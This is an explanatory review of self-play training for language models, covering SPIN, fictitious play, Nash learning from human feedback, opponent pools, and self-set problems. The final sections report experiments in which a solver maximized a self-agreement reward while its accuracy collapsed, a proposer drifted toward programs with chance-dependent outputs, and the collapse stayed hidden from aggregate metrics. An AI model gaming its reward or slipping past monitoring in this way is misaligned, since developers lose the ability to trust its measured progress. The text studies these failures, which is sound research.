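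The comparison with the initial model accounts for 1.7 of the 2.9 points by which T-SPIN finished ahead of SPIN. Most of T-SPIN's total gain came from following checkable instructions, where its score rose from 2.76 to 31.08, and from GSM8K math problems, where it rose from 25.85 to 40.67. SPIN also made large gains on instructions, reaching 22.88.

Dropping the reference policy changes where T-SPIN's exact process settles. Without the initial model's answers, and with α = 1, the best policy in each round is proportional to p/π_t. In the example with an 80% target, the model's probability would alternate between 20% and 94% forever. Adding the comparison with the initial model's answers at w = 0.1 gives 94%, 39%, 85%, 52% and 79%. The swings shrink toward 68%, so the fixed opponent stabilizes the process, but below the target. Real training takes small steps from the previous checkpoint and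 may never come close to these exact solutions. The added term also relies on later answers being better than the initial model's. If a round made the model worse, the term would reinforce the change.

SPIN looked better in a separate comparison by Li and colleagues, who ran it for three rounds on three models. Its average score over four benchmarks rose every round on two models and fell by 0.1 points in the last round on the other. This is consistent with the other experiments, where SPIN peaked in the third round. SPACE scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than SPIN at the end on all three models.

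The same paper proves that a general form of this training approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. But the proof covers the average of all the policies produced during training, while developers normally keep only the last one. The last policy may still be good if there is a fixed set of target answers, but otherwise the difference between it and the average can be large.

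### Beating every predecessor without improving

In preference-based self-play, the model generates all the answers and a judge picks the winners. The judge's preferences can be non-transitive. For example, a model might have three strategies where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

If the latest checkpoint plays A, the best response is C. The best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. Training against the latest checkpoint therefore cycles through these three strategies forever, and the fourth checkpoint is identical to the first. A chart of each checkpoint's win rate against its predecessor would still look like steady progress, because every new checkpoint wins 70% of the time.

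Training against the average of all past checkpoints behaves differently. Game theorists call this fictitious play. At each round, the model adopts whichever strategy does best against the whole history, and then joins that history itself. Starting from A, and keeping the current strategy in case of a tie, the history develops as follows:

| Checkpoints so far | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Best win rate against the mixture |
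|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 51.6% |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | 32.4% | 35.1% | 50.5% |

The history of checkpoints approaches an even mixture of strategies, which no strategy can beat more than half the time. Progress is slow because the model plays each strategy for longer and longer before switching. The last checkpoint is still a single strategy that loses 70% of its contests against the right opponent. To benefit from the mixture, developers would have to choose a past checkpoint at random for each request or train one model to imitate the mixture.

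### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback looks for the stable mixture directly. Two policies play a game in which each tries to win as often as possible while staying close to the SFT model:

J(π₁, π₂) = P( π₁ beats π₂ ) − β · KL( π₁ ‖ π_ref ) + β · KL( π₂ ‖ π_ref ).

The first player maximizes J and the second minimizes it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. With a positive β, this game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy, π*. It satisfies

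π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P( y beats π* )/β ).

This is the usual KL-penalized optimum with the win rate against π* as the reward. The opponent is the solution itself, so training has to find the opponent and the best response to it together.

The usual method is mirror descent. With η for the step size, one exact step is

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp( η · P( y beats π_t ) ).

Like the mixture rule for moving reference policies, this combines the previous policy with a fixed one. In the three-strategy cycle, the fixed policy determines whether training converges. Suppose π_ref gives each strategy a third and training starts close to that mixture. With η = 1 and no penalty, the policy spirals outward, and its distance from the even mixture grows by about 0.7% per round. Adding a penalty with β = 0.1 makes that distance shrink by about 9% per round, so the last policy converges and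 there is no need to store the average.

The distance shrinks more slowly with a weaker penalty. At the best step size, it shrinks by 24% per round with β = 0.1 but by 0.4% with β = 0.01.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium. If π_ref gives A 80% and B and C 10% each, then with β = 0.1 the equilibrium policy gives A 58%, B 8% and C 34%. A player who always chose C would beat this equilibrium policy 60% of the time. The equilibrium is stable only if all players are penalized for deviating from the same reference policy, so the choice of reference policy still matters.

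Later methods mostly differ in how they estimate win rates and choose opponents. According to the overview in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, the original version trained a preference model and played against a blend of the current and reference policies. SPPO estimates each answer's win rate from samples and updates the policy to match. INPO avoids estimating win rates by training on pairs with a squared loss. MNPO adds more players, which may include past checkpoints or different models.

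These methods can miss rare answers because they sample from the current policy. The same paper constructs a game in which INPO, with probability at least 1/2, makes no real progress until it has drawn about e^(1/(4β))/8 samples. This is no obstacle at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it means 9 billion samples. The game is a worst case, in which an answer that would expose the policy's weakness almost never appears. The paper proposes training a separate explorer to look for opponents that reveal poorly understood parts of the game. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a practical version beat the other methods given equal compute.

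### Latest checkpoint, pool or league

A developer who can't compute an equilibrium still has to choose the model's opponents. Using only the latest checkpoint takes the least storage. Adding a pool of past checkpoints makes the model less likely to win by exploiting one opponent's habits or to forget how to beat an old strategy. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against earlier ones. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system from the same year, used a league made up of its main agents, their past checkpoints, and "exploiters" trained solely to find the main agents' weaknesses.

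Language models seem to learn the most from opponents of similar strength, which are also the most informative opponents for evaluation. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model play six games, including Connect Four and a simplified poker. It played against random moves, itself, or a search program set to one of six strengths. Before training, the model won 57% of games against random moves, 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest. Training on the games against itself produced the highest average win rate against four test opponents.

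Self-play gave the model the most varied moves and the most even split between good and bad ones. The researchers tried to reproduce this advantage in the games against the weakest search program by repeating examples until the numbers matched. Performance fell, so the benefit didn't come from the quantity of data or the balance alone. Equal strength doesn't fully explain the benefit either, because the random opponent was almost as evenly matched. The study didn't test past checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether a pool of them would have been a better opponent than the current model.

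Agents trained only against their own earlier checkpoints can also do worse against outside opponents. *Alpha-Kitten*, a November 2026 study of a card game, trained agents for 1.25 million games against a growing pool of their own snapshots. One recipe reserved a minimum share of games for fixed opponents from outside the pool. It gave the best result among the recipes, with language models scoring only 7.3% against its agents. The same pool without the reserved share gave the worst result.

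But the agents that reserved a share of games for fixed opponents did badly in a playoff among 20 trained agents, with an average rank of 17.7. Agents from another recipe averaged 5.4, although language models scored 11.6% against them. Fixed opponents thus helped against outsiders but did not make the agents strong against other agents trained by self-play. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because there were only three runs of the recipe that reserved games and nine of the other.

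Opponents can also be different models. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some models in a pool answer the same request and the rest judge the answers. The system gives more weight to judges that have won more contests. Early in training the system favors mismatched opponents, whose contests have clear winners, and later it moves toward close matches.

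Hahn and colleagues compared this system with Sparta Alignment, an earlier method that favors opponents of similar reputation throughout. When both used DPO, the new system scored higher on the math benchmark MATH in all three pools of models, with 0.857 against 0.820, 0.889 against 0.853 and 0.882 against 0.854. Its average over 12 benchmarks was higher in two pools and slightly lower in the third. But the new system also learns which requests are most useful for training, while Sparta Alignment picks them at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opponent choice. The opponents were also other models in the pool, not past checkpoints.

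### When the model also sets the problems

In the most self-contained form of self-play, one copy of the model proposes problems and another solves them. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Both the opponent and the problems used to test the model change as it trains.

A model can improve by training on problems it sets itself. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.6 on seven math benchmarks. Training on self-set problems raised the average to 46.4 with a method called Absolute Zero, 49.1 with R-Zero and 52.6 with R-Diverse, whose full version runs for five rounds instead of three. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes collapse as the default outcome when nothing outside the model filters the problems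 or checks the answers.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated those two safeguards. Their proposer wrote a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicted the output. A data gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished and gave the same output both times. The solver's reward was based either on the program's real output or on agreement, the share of its 16 sampled answers that matched. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver missed either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

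The researchers repeated the experiment in a toy language where every valid program has exactly one whole number as its output. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the toy language:

| Data gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's standard | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
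| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Training worked under every reward, even agreement, when the gate was on. Every Python run without the gate collapsed, even though all the runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

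The collapse had two causes. The first was the agreement reward, whose reference point is the solver's own other answers. If all 16 answers give the same wrong output, each earns the maximum reward, and since none scores above the group's average, training doesn't push the solver away from that output. The agreement reward reached its maximum within about 200 steps while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The second cause was a proposer that used real outputs, which sped up the collapse, apparently because clean, well-formed problems made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

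When rewards were based on real outputs, the proposer drifted toward programs whose output depended on chance, for example on the order in which Python lists a set's elements. A correct answer to such a program may not match the recorded one, so the reward is useless for training. In the toy language, which can't express such programs, runs with real-output rewards stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate.

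Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, but the gate is itself an outside check because it runs each program in a real interpreter. In the toy language, grounded rewards can also prevent collapse when the problems are unambiguous, although those runs didn't clearly improve. These experiments don't cover essays or advice, where no interpreter can tell a sound problem from a broken one.

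Small leaks in the gate were hard to detect from held-out accuracy. With agreement rewards and 5% of the rejected programs let through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but 0.004 with a 40% leak. Even then, a broader average that included other coding tasks stayed slightly above its starting value, so developers who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

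In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy after 500 steps was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate throughout. The late leak unexpectedly lowered accuracy more than the same leak from the start, which may mean that results vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate doesn't keep the model improving indefinitely. Learning was fastest in the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. After that the solver mostly practiced on old ones, and progress stopped around step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems qualified for use. Loosening the gate didn't bring in more useful problems, so Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.
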